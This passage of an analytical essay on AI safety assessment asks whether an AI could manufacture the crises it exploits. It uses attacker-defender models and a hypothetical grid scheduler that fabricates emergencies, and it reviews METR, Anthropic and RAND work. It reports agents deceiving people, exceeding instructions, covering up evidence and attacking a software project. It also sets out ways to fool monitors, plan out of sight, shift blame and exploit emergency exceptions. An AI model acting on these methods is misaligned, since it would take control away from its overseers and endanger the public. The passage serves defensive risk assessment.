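Another example has two possible targets, A and B. An attack on A has a 30 per cent chance of succeeding and an attack on B has a 60 per cent chance. A successful attack on an undefended target would kill a million people. The defender can protect one target heavily, which would cut the deaths there to 100,000, or protect both lightly, which would cut the deaths at either to 200,000.

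The attacker can attack only once and wants to succeed. The obvious prediction is an attack on B, so the defender should protect B heavily.

But suppose the attacker can first find out whether an attack on B would work. There is a 60 per cent chance that it would, in which case the attacker goes ahead. Otherwise the attacker turns to A. Protecting B heavily then saves

0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives

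on average, whereas protecting both lightly saves

0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000.

The defender's original probabilities were accurate, but they led to the wrong decision because they left out what the attacker could learn before acting.

The defender may not know what the attacker can learn. Brown and Cox recommend *robust optimisation*, which means listing the possibilities and choosing the defence whose worst result is least bad. Their figures imply the following average numbers of deaths.

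| What the attacker can find out first | Protect B heavily | Protect both lightly |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether an attack on B would work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each attack would work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

Protecting both is worse if the attacker can learn nothing, but its worst result is 144,000 deaths rather than 342,000.

In the last row, the attacker gives up if neither attack would work, so the chance of any attack falls from 100 to 72 per cent. Brown and Cox describe this as the case with the lowest risk. That seems wrong, because every attack that happens succeeds, so the chance of a successful attack is 72 per cent, compared with 60 per cent if the attacker can learn nothing. An AI that made few attempts to cause a crisis could likewise be more dangerous than one that made many.

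#### Attackers who read the assessment

An attacker who can see the defender's risk assessment may act on it. In another of their examples, experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. The attacker avoids the top two, because the defender may be ready for them, and the bottom two, because they probably wouldn't work. That leaves the third, which the attacker carries out, so the attacks the experts thought most likely have no chance of happening. If the attacker instead trusts the experts to know which attack would work best, the attacker carries out whichever one they ranked first, even if they chose it at random.

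A power grid's scheduler might well be able to read the utility's list of most serious risks, because scheduling requires much of the same information.

#### Records of past attempts

The record of past attacks can also mislead the defender. Brown and Cox imagine one in which 46 per cent of type A attacks succeeded but only 11 per cent of type B attacks did. The defender would naturally spend the money on stopping type A.

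However, some attackers were well trained and others weren't. Trained attackers succeeded in 50 per cent of type A attacks and 91 per cent of type B attacks, while untrained attackers succeeded in 5 and 10 per cent. Type B was easier for both groups, but it looked harder overall because untrained attackers had made almost all the type B attempts. If better defences against type A pushed attackers towards type B, each group would succeed about twice as often.

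Records of AI systems trying to make openings could mislead in the same way. If most attempts came from weak systems, a low success rate would reflect the systems' weakness more than the difficulty of causing a crisis.

### What remains of the formula

Ezell and a colleague answered in a letter that their critics had overlooked the obvious fact that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know. They also complained that nobody had shown that methods based on toy examples would work for real problems. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, Brown and Cox (2011) replied that analysts can't take account of knowledge they don't have, and that a toy example is enough to disprove a general claim.

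They are less careful about expert judgement. They cite Philip Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* as evidence that experts predict the actions of other countries and leaders slightly worse than random guessing. That would be a reason to distrust almost any estimate of *q*. But participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe noted that well-calibrated generalist forecasters can do about as well as specialists on some questions, though it was unclear whether this would extend to technical questions about AI.

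Ezell also pointed to a military early-warning system that aimed for 80 per cent accuracy. Brown and Cox quote an evaluation of it which found that a very crude model could come close to that target, mostly by predicting that the last outcome would repeat. Such a model misses the start of every new conflict. An assessor who predicts next year's crises from last year's could likewise have an excellent record and still miss the first crisis that an AI causes.

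Brown and Cox's examples don't show that probability fails when the hazard can think. An analyst who included the attacker's research in the two-target problem would get the right answer by ordinary multiplication, and they accept that modelling what an attacker might learn is possible. Ezell and his colleagues can therefore still hold that a probability describes what the analyst knows, but it doesn't follow that an analyst can assign a single probability to the attacker's choice and keep it when the defences change. So for AI, a rate of openings estimated under one set of precautions may be wrong under another.

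### Modelling the agent's decision

*Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (Banks, Gallego and colleagues, 2020) describes adversarial risk analysis, a way to estimate what an opponent will do by working through the opponent's own decision. The defender is unsure what the attacker wants, believes and can do, so she assigns probabilities to the possibilities. She draws one possible attacker at random, works out that attacker's best action, and repeats this many times. If 300 of 1,000 simulated attackers choose target A, she estimates a 30 per cent chance of an attack on A. She then chooses the defence that does best on average.

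The opening-rate model has so far assumed that the agent tries once every two years, whether or not trying is a good idea. An improved version assumes that the agent knows its own *q*, knows that half of failed tries would end its chances, and does whatever gives it the best chance of an opening. The weak agent now waits, which raises its chance from 15 to 22 per cent. The strong agent still tries, and its chance remains 54 per cent. The average over the two rises from 35 to 38 per cent, because the weak agent no longer exposes itself through failed tries.

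The estimate also depends on what people do. Suppose an agent has a *q* of 0.1. If half of failed attempts to make an opening are fatal, it tries, and has about a 25 per cent chance of an opening. If people make every failure fatal, it is better off waiting, and has a 22 per cent chance. Its chance of an opening is only slightly lower, but people no longer have to deal with its failed attempts, which might have done damage.

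Real agents may not calculate like this. Banks and colleagues call uncertainty about how an opponent makes decisions "concept uncertainty", and they allow the defender to model a mix of several kinds of opponent. Claude Mythos 5's behaviour is a good reason to do this for AI. In replays of its attack on a software project, it carried on whether or not it had strong evidence that the maintainer was a real person. An assessor might therefore assume that some agents weigh their chances and others continue what they have started regardless.

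Adversarial risk analysis has worked on simpler problems. *Adversarial Graph Traversal* (2026) studies how to choose a convoy's route through a city during an insurgency, and finds that a traveller who uses the method has an advantage. But Banks and colleagues warn that all the versions they describe take significant effort. The answer also depends on the defender's beliefs about the opponent, and people have much less experience with AI agents that want a crisis than with insurgents.

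#### Planning for the worst attack

*Defender–attacker–defender models* avoid the need to guess what the attacker wants. Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2006), in *Defending Critical Infrastructure*, applied models of this family to America's emergency oil reserves, to a section of its border and to an electricity network. The defender moves first and decides what to protect. The attacker sees this and does as much damage as possible. The defender then runs whatever is left as well as possible. If *d* is the protection, *a* the attack and *y* the response, the problem is to find

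min over *d* of [max over *a* of [min over *y* of damage(*d*, *a*, *y*)]].

This expression contains no probability of attack, so a utility with no idea whether anyone would attack could still use it to find out which three substations would be worst to lose together, and how much of the city it could supply without them. The utility would have to decide how large an attack to plan for, because there is nothing to optimise if the attacker can destroy everything.

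Banks and colleagues complain that game theory tends to produce pessimistic and expensive answers because it assumes that opponents will do the most damaging thing they can, when many are less ruthless or less calculating than that. A utility that planned for the worst possible attack might spend money on protection that would be better spent on ordinary maintenance.

These models also assume that whoever responds to the attack is on the defender's side. The Center for Infrastructure Defense's *What We Do* describes the defender as the network's operator, who runs it as well as possible after the disruption. If the scheduler caused the blackout and also directed the repairs, it would choose both *a* and *y*. The utility would then have to replace the last "min" with "max". The damage could be much greater, because the scheduler could send the repair crews to the wrong places.

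## When can openings still be treated as external, and what should safety assessments do when they cannot?

To start a war between two great powers, an AI would have to deceive intelligence agencies, predict how both governments would react and hide its own role. An AI with those abilities could perhaps take what it wanted without a war. If so, assessors could ignore manufactured openings, because any system able to create one wouldn't need it.

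People could also lose control of AI without a crisis. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, the Institute for Security and Technology expects this to happen gradually, as models gain influence over social and economic life. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, includes cases where people have relied on AI for so long that they have lost the skills to manage without it, or can't agree to switch it off.

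But this objection assumes that an AI would stop needing a crisis at about the same time as it became able to cause one. An AI below some level of capability can do serious harm only if a war or disaster happens to occur, while one above some higher level can do it without a crisis. Between these levels there may be a range in which an AI still needs a crisis but can cause one, and the wider that range is, the more manufactured crises matter.

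Suppose, for illustration, that AI capability doubles every six months, and that an AI needs four times as much capability to do without a crisis as to cause one. A leading developer's best model would then be in the middle range for a year. If it got openings at the same rate as the strong agent in the opening-rate model, it would have a 22 per cent chance of an opening during that year, compared with 5 per cent if it could only wait. If the middle range lasted three months, the chances would be 6 and 1 per cent.

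The danger would continue after the best models left the middle range, because cheaper models would enter it later. The range's boundaries also depend on the AI's goal. A scheduler trying to hide one bad approval may need only a busy control room, while one trying to keep permanent control of the grid might need a national emergency.

### How wide is the middle range?

There may be only a narrow range of capability in which an AI could cause a crisis and would still need one, mainly because causing a crisis and succeeding without one take many of the same skills. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes agents that could finish software projects that take human experts days or weeks, at least where progress was easy to check. They did much worse on challenges that required strategic judgement, stealth and an understanding of adversaries. An agent would need all three to manufacture a large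 crisis undetected. If AIs acquire these skills last, an AI that has them may already have everything else it needs to succeed without a crisis.

On the other hand, breaking something is easier than surviving the consequences. Gruetzemacher lists five kinds of infrastructure that an advanced AI would need to operate worldwide: data centres, networks, autonomous robots, production, and power generation and distribution. An AI might be able to black out a city long before it could keep its own data centres running without human engineers. Similarly, when Sable releases its disease, it can kill people but can't yet do without them. The human record also suggests a wide range of ability in which an actor can start a crisis but still needs one to succeed. The Mukden officers, for example, could start a battle but couldn't have taken Manchuria without one.

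The affordances that people grant can move either end of the range. The scheduler needs little skill to fabricate an emergency if engineers trust its fault reports. Those reports don't help it much when it has no emergency to report, so this affordance widens the range. If the utility also connected the scheduler to the circuit breakers, the scheduler might no longer need an emergency. That would narrow the range but make the grid less safe.

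Security measures can also widen the gap between the harm an AI can do on ordinary days and the harm it can do in an emergency. Suppose a utility requires two engineers to approve every switch its AI scheduler makes, except in an emergency. The scheduler can now do less harm on ordinary days, but it is just as able to cause an emergency and has more to gain from one. The rule is still a good one, but the utility has to guard the emergency exception.

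The middle range is probably wide for AI that works inside infrastructure, armies or governments, because people there respond to alarms quickly and with a lot of power. It may be narrow or empty for an agent whose only aim is to copy itself to another computer, since it might be able to do that without a crisis even if it didn't know how to cause one.

### When the external assumption is good enough

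Treating openings as external is a fair approximation if the AI has little influence over them. In the opening-rate model, openings the AI creates stay below a tenth of the total only if fewer than about one attempt in ninety succeeds. An AI that could only answer questions about the grid would probably meet this condition. But if ten copies each tried independently, their success rate would have to be below about one in nine hundred, so an operator could break the condition by running more copies of the same model or by giving it a new permission.

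*Short horizons* also help, because a model that answers one question and keeps no memory has little time to prepare anything. This condition fails if something carries over between sessions, like the accounts that one agent in the AISI test left for later agents. Short horizons also offer little protection against false alarms, which can take effect within minutes.

Some events, such as earthquakes and solar storms (bursts of activity on the sun that can disrupt power grids), are beyond the control of any person or AI. Geological and astronomical records will therefore remain a good guide to how often these events happen, however capable AI becomes. They are a worse guide to how often the events create openings, because the scheduler can still influence how much spare capacity the grid has when a solar storm arrives, and somebody can invent earthquake damage, as happened in Lancaster.

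Official lists of emergencies don't always make this distinction. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents with earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics. A planner who has to keep hospitals open can sensibly group these together, but an assessor estimating how often each will happen has to separate the earthquakes from the cyberattacks.

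Finally, it may not matter whether an AI can cause a crisis if people grow more careful during one, because the AI would then have less freedom than before. There is some evidence of this at AI companies. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, built a new monitor for them, and extended its monitoring to most other internal use of its most advanced agents.

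In that case, however, people were worried about AI itself. In a flood or a war, they may be suspicious of looters or a foreign government instead, and want more help from AI. A false flag would break this condition, because it is designed to direct everyone's caution at somebody else.

### What METR means by opportunity

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* covered the period from 16 February to 16 March 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI. METR then asked whether agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs by itself without people's knowledge or permission.

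METR defines means as the harmful actions that agents could take, motive as whether they might attempt them, and opportunity as whether the attempts could succeed, given the company's safeguards. Opportunity in this sense depends mostly on monitoring and security, which stay in place until somebody changes them, and has little to do with storms or wars.

METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make one highly robust. They couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going against a high-priority effort by the company to shut it down. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions, but METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which one had done something egregious to gain long-term power. This is somewhat reassuring about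 manufactured openings, because causing a crisis to get more authority later would be that kind of power-seeking.

#### Could the agents change it?

METR's evidence suggests that sufficiently capable agents could change their own opportunity. The companies' monitoring caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but its quality varied. A METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misaligned model, and disabled or fooled some of the monitors with modest effort. If the monitors had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, they would have caught the plan almost immediately. METR therefore thinks that current models would find it very difficult to do the same, because they have to do their hardest reasoning in readable text.

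So the agents had little opportunity partly because they couldn't plan in private. A model that could plan in private would have more opportunity, even if the company changed nothing. METR has also warned that means, motive and opportunity "could all significantly increase" within months, as quoted in Secure AI Now's campaign newsletter *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*.

METR's answer is to repeat the assessment periodically. This works well if opportunity changes slowly, for instance because companies give agents more permissions each quarter, but less well if an agent can change its own opportunity between assessments.

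METR's most reassuring findings also depend on the company being able to investigate. A company whose security team was busy with a cyberattack, or whose staff couldn't get to work because of a flood, would find it harder to make a high-priority effort against a rogue deployment. An assessor could find out how much harder by running a drill with half the team absent.

#### What METR didn't assess

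The assessment didn't cover AI in utilities, ministries or armed forces, where an agent might find it easier to cause a public crisis.

METR also says that it didn't design the pilot to hold companies robustly to account. Any company could have withdrawn without the public being told, and could ask METR to remove non-public information about it. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It stands by its conclusions, but readers shouldn't infer much from its not mentioning a particular problem.

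METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. Its list of updates up to 5 November includes no second *Frontier Risk Report*, but does include a three-week test of OpenAI's monitoring by one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. The two testers found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR argued that developers should protect the tools that record what agents do as carefully as their most important security systems, because agents are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

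### Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's August 2026 report raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", as rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes. Anthropic's earlier assessment of Claude Mythos Preview describes the danger as coming from a model "with access to powerful affordances within an organization". This description is cautious in that it doesn't require the model to win its access first, but it focuses on what a model already has rather than what people might give it in an emergency.

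The August report considers eight ways a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe, including sabotaging safety research, copying itself to outside computers, running secretly inside Anthropic and undermining decisions within major governments. Causing a public crisis to benefit from the reaction is not one of the eight, though a model that could undermine a government's decisions might be able to cause such a crisis.

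Anthropic argues that its list is good enough for this purpose. Zvi Mowshowitz disagrees in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). He argues that when developers list eight dangers and explain how they have dealt with each, we learn little about how they would cope with a danger they hadn't thought of. That seems right, and a manufactured crisis is a plausible example of such a danger.

Anthropic also breaks each risk into the probability of a certain kind of misalignment, the harm expected if it occurs, and the fraction of that harm that nobody prevents. Mowshowitz accepts that the total risk is the product of these three factors, but doubts that anyone can measure them.

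A crisis makes the last of them particularly hard to measure. Suppose that nine out of ten incidents happen in ordinary times. Each would do one unit of harm, and people prevent 95 per cent of it. The tenth happens during a crisis, would do ten units of harm, and people prevent only half. The average harm that remains is

0.9 × 1 × 5% + 0.1 × 10 × 50% ≈ 0.55 units.

An assessor who had observed only ordinary times would multiply the average harm before prevention, 1.9 units, by 5 per cent and get about 0.1. If the AI could time its actions to a crisis or cause one, so that half of all incidents happened during crises, the true figure would rise to about 2.5. The formula would still be correct, but nobody could get the numbers it needs from the company's ordinary records.

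Part of Anthropic's case is that a model would have to think about a serious attack so often that the company would catch it at least once. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic's AI had unintended internet access in 141,006 test runs, three of which involved hacking real websites, and that the company noticed only when it carried out a large review afterwards. Catching the model would also require someone to read the alert, which is less likely in a crisis.

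The August report covers misalignment risks only from models that existed at the time, and the assumption that openings are external is most defensible for those models. Present models may well have too little influence over wars and blackouts for any openings they create to matter much. But that conclusion doesn't carry over to a more capable model, or to the same model in a job with more authority.

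Outside reviewers provide some check on these reports. In May 2026, METR judged that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the catastrophic risk from AI automating research was very low. METR has since reviewed the August report's section on misalignment.

### Capability thresholds

A developer can set a capability threshold instead of estimating a probability. The developer decides in advance which dangerous abilities would require more safeguards or a delay, then tests each new model for them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has such thresholds. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

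A capability threshold has one big advantage here: it doesn't involve opportunity. A developer that restricts any model able to attack power grids doesn't have to estimate how often a storm will make the attack easier, so it can't get that estimate wrong. A threshold for hacking would also cover one of the main ways an AI could cause a crisis.

However, a capability threshold doesn't account for affordances, the actions a model's deployment allows it to take. A scheduler that both reports faults and responds to them could pass every laboratory test and still be able to cause an emergency. Developers would also need to limit where people could use the model, but they often don't know what permissions a customer will grant.

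Companies can also move their thresholds. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic has reworded some of its thresholds, and that the one for new biological weapons now depends only on whether a model could replace scarce human expertise. Mowshowitz expects any leading developer to change or ignore a threshold if one of its models crosses it in a way that seems harmless, although Anthropic and OpenAI seem to have made good release decisions so far. Developers may sometimes have good reasons to relax a rule, but Mowshowitz wants them to be held to a much higher standard of justification, especially when they do so in response to a pending event.

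A war or a large cyberattack would be the most persuasive kind of pending event. If officials asked a company to release a restricted model to help with the defence, the company might abandon the threshold within a week. An AI that could cause such an emergency would then have some influence over the rule meant to restrict it.

### Assessing a system that might make its own opening

An assessor who doesn't know whether a system could cause a crisis can assume that one has happened, and test whether the safeguards would hold with the grid short of capacity, the telephones unreliable and most of the engineers busy. Bank regulators similarly test whether a bank would survive a severe recession, without estimating when one will come. But safeguards good enough for the worst crisis in a decade may be too expensive to maintain the rest of the time.

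It would also help to list the permissions that an emergency would unlock, alongside the system's standing affordances. Utilities and governments often write their emergency procedures in advance, so an auditor can read them before the system goes live. If the procedures let the scheduler switch lines without approval whenever it reports a serious fault, the auditor should treat that power as already available to the scheduler.

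For a system that has some influence over crises, the assessor should estimate the chance of an opening separately for each version and set of permissions. This is a lot of work, so it is probably worth doing only for systems that can affect large numbers of people or that report on the emergencies they respond to.

### Confirming that an emergency is real

A fabricated emergency is much less useful to an AI if people check it through a channel the AI doesn't control. For the scheduler, that might be an engineer at the substation or a meter whose readings don't pass through the scheduler's software.

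An exercise by RAND, an American research organisation, gives some idea of what governments would need to check. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour games in which players, including current and former officials and analysts, took the roles of senior American national security officials. They first learned that a huge cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the game, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack and were spreading through computer systems around the world.

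The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. They said an attack by China would be an act of war, and the United States would have to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. An attack by a rogue AI would require rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks. Doing both would be very difficult. An AI that got China blamed for a week could therefore turn the United States against China when the United States needed its help.

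The players wanted a faster way to identify attackers. In one game, they also said the AI would probably have compromised ordinary telecommunications, so officials would need a separate system they could trust. All four groups thought international cooperation would be vital, and said a private channel to China, set up in advance, would help.

They also discussed measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that the attacker might have reached. With these measures, an AI gains less by shifting the blame.

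Checking takes time, and people may not be willing to wait. The players said that not knowing whether more attacks were coming would push them towards more aggressive action. In a real attack, a ten-minute delay might lead to deaths. Acting first makes sense if the action does little harm and is easy to reverse, as when Network Rail stopped its trains before inspecting the bridge. If the response would start a war or give an AI more power, people should confirm what happened before acting.

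Four games can't show how real officials would behave, and the designers decided in advance that an AI was to blame. But it is useful to know that experienced people found that the choice depended heavily on a fact they didn't have.

### Permissions under time pressure

Stix and colleagues recommend giving an AI system only the permissions it needs for its task. Users are most likely to grant extra permissions in an emergency, so one safeguard is to refuse any new ones until the emergency is over.

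That rule could do harm. In all four RAND games, at least some players argued that defending against AI-enabled cyberattacks would probably require AI too, and they wanted plans for developing and deploying it quickly. Gruetzemacher also lists using another AI as a countermeasure among the mildest responses to a hostile AI. The players may well be right, since human defenders can't keep up with an attack that changes every few seconds. If a utility refused all extra help from AI, people might lose power for days longer than necessary.

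A compromise is to set the rules for emergency permissions before an emergency. In June, a utility could decide which extra permissions an AI system may receive during a winter storm, who has to approve them and when they expire. With a three-day limit, for example, the permissions would lapse even if everyone forgot about them. The utility could also give emergency powers to a different system from the one that reported the emergency, preferably one that isn't a copy of the same model.

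This still has drawbacks. The June rules may not fit the January storm, and the utility would have to employ enough engineers to manage without the scheduler in case nobody approved the extra permissions. Those engineers would look unnecessary in most years.

### Response plans

Governments have done little to decide what would count as an AI emergency. In another RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They recommend that governments and developers agree on a definition and on warning signs. They also recommend that developers write and regularly practise procedures for raising the alarm, and prepare rapid, flexible ways to contain a system.

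An emergency plan gives a deceptive AI less room to exploit people's confusion. Officials who have already decided what evidence they need before closing a network depend less on whoever advises them during the emergency. They should probably keep the plan where the AI can't read it.

Gruetzemacher suggests different plans for accidents and for hostile systems. Accidents, such as many automated systems competing for electricity faster than people can intervene, call for automatic circuit-breakers like those that halt trading in a falling stock market. A hostile AI adapts to what people do, so the response should escalate in deliberate steps, each with proper authorisation. The mildest steps are closer monitoring and isolating particular machines, and the most extreme is shutting down power and production. People would have to remove the threat before relaxing these measures, or the AI might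 start again.

Automatic responses are fast but predictable, so an AI that would gain from a shutdown could exploit them. Deliberate steps are harder to exploit but may come too late. An official might have to choose between them without knowing whether the incident was an accident. Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of the framework, although the response should still work if they go badly. This is a large omission for manufactured crises, where the most important question may be whether the emergency is real.

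The response could itself do terrible harm. Gruetzemacher warns that losing power could affect life-support equipment on an enormous scale, and that losing digital infrastructure could disrupt supply chains. Leaders would understandably hesitate, which could benefit an AI.

Gruetzemacher therefore recommends preparing society to withstand a shutdown, for example by securing supplies of food and medicine and adding spare capacity to the power system. If leaders know that the harm from a shutdown would be manageable, they are more likely to order one when necessary. Gruetzemacher also expects such preparation to deter an AI weighing its chances of taking over, though it wouldn't deter one that carries on regardless, as Mythos 5 did in the replays. Food stocks and spare transformers are also useful in earthquakes and ordinary storms, so a government could justify much of the spending even if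 it thought an AI-made crisis very unlikely.
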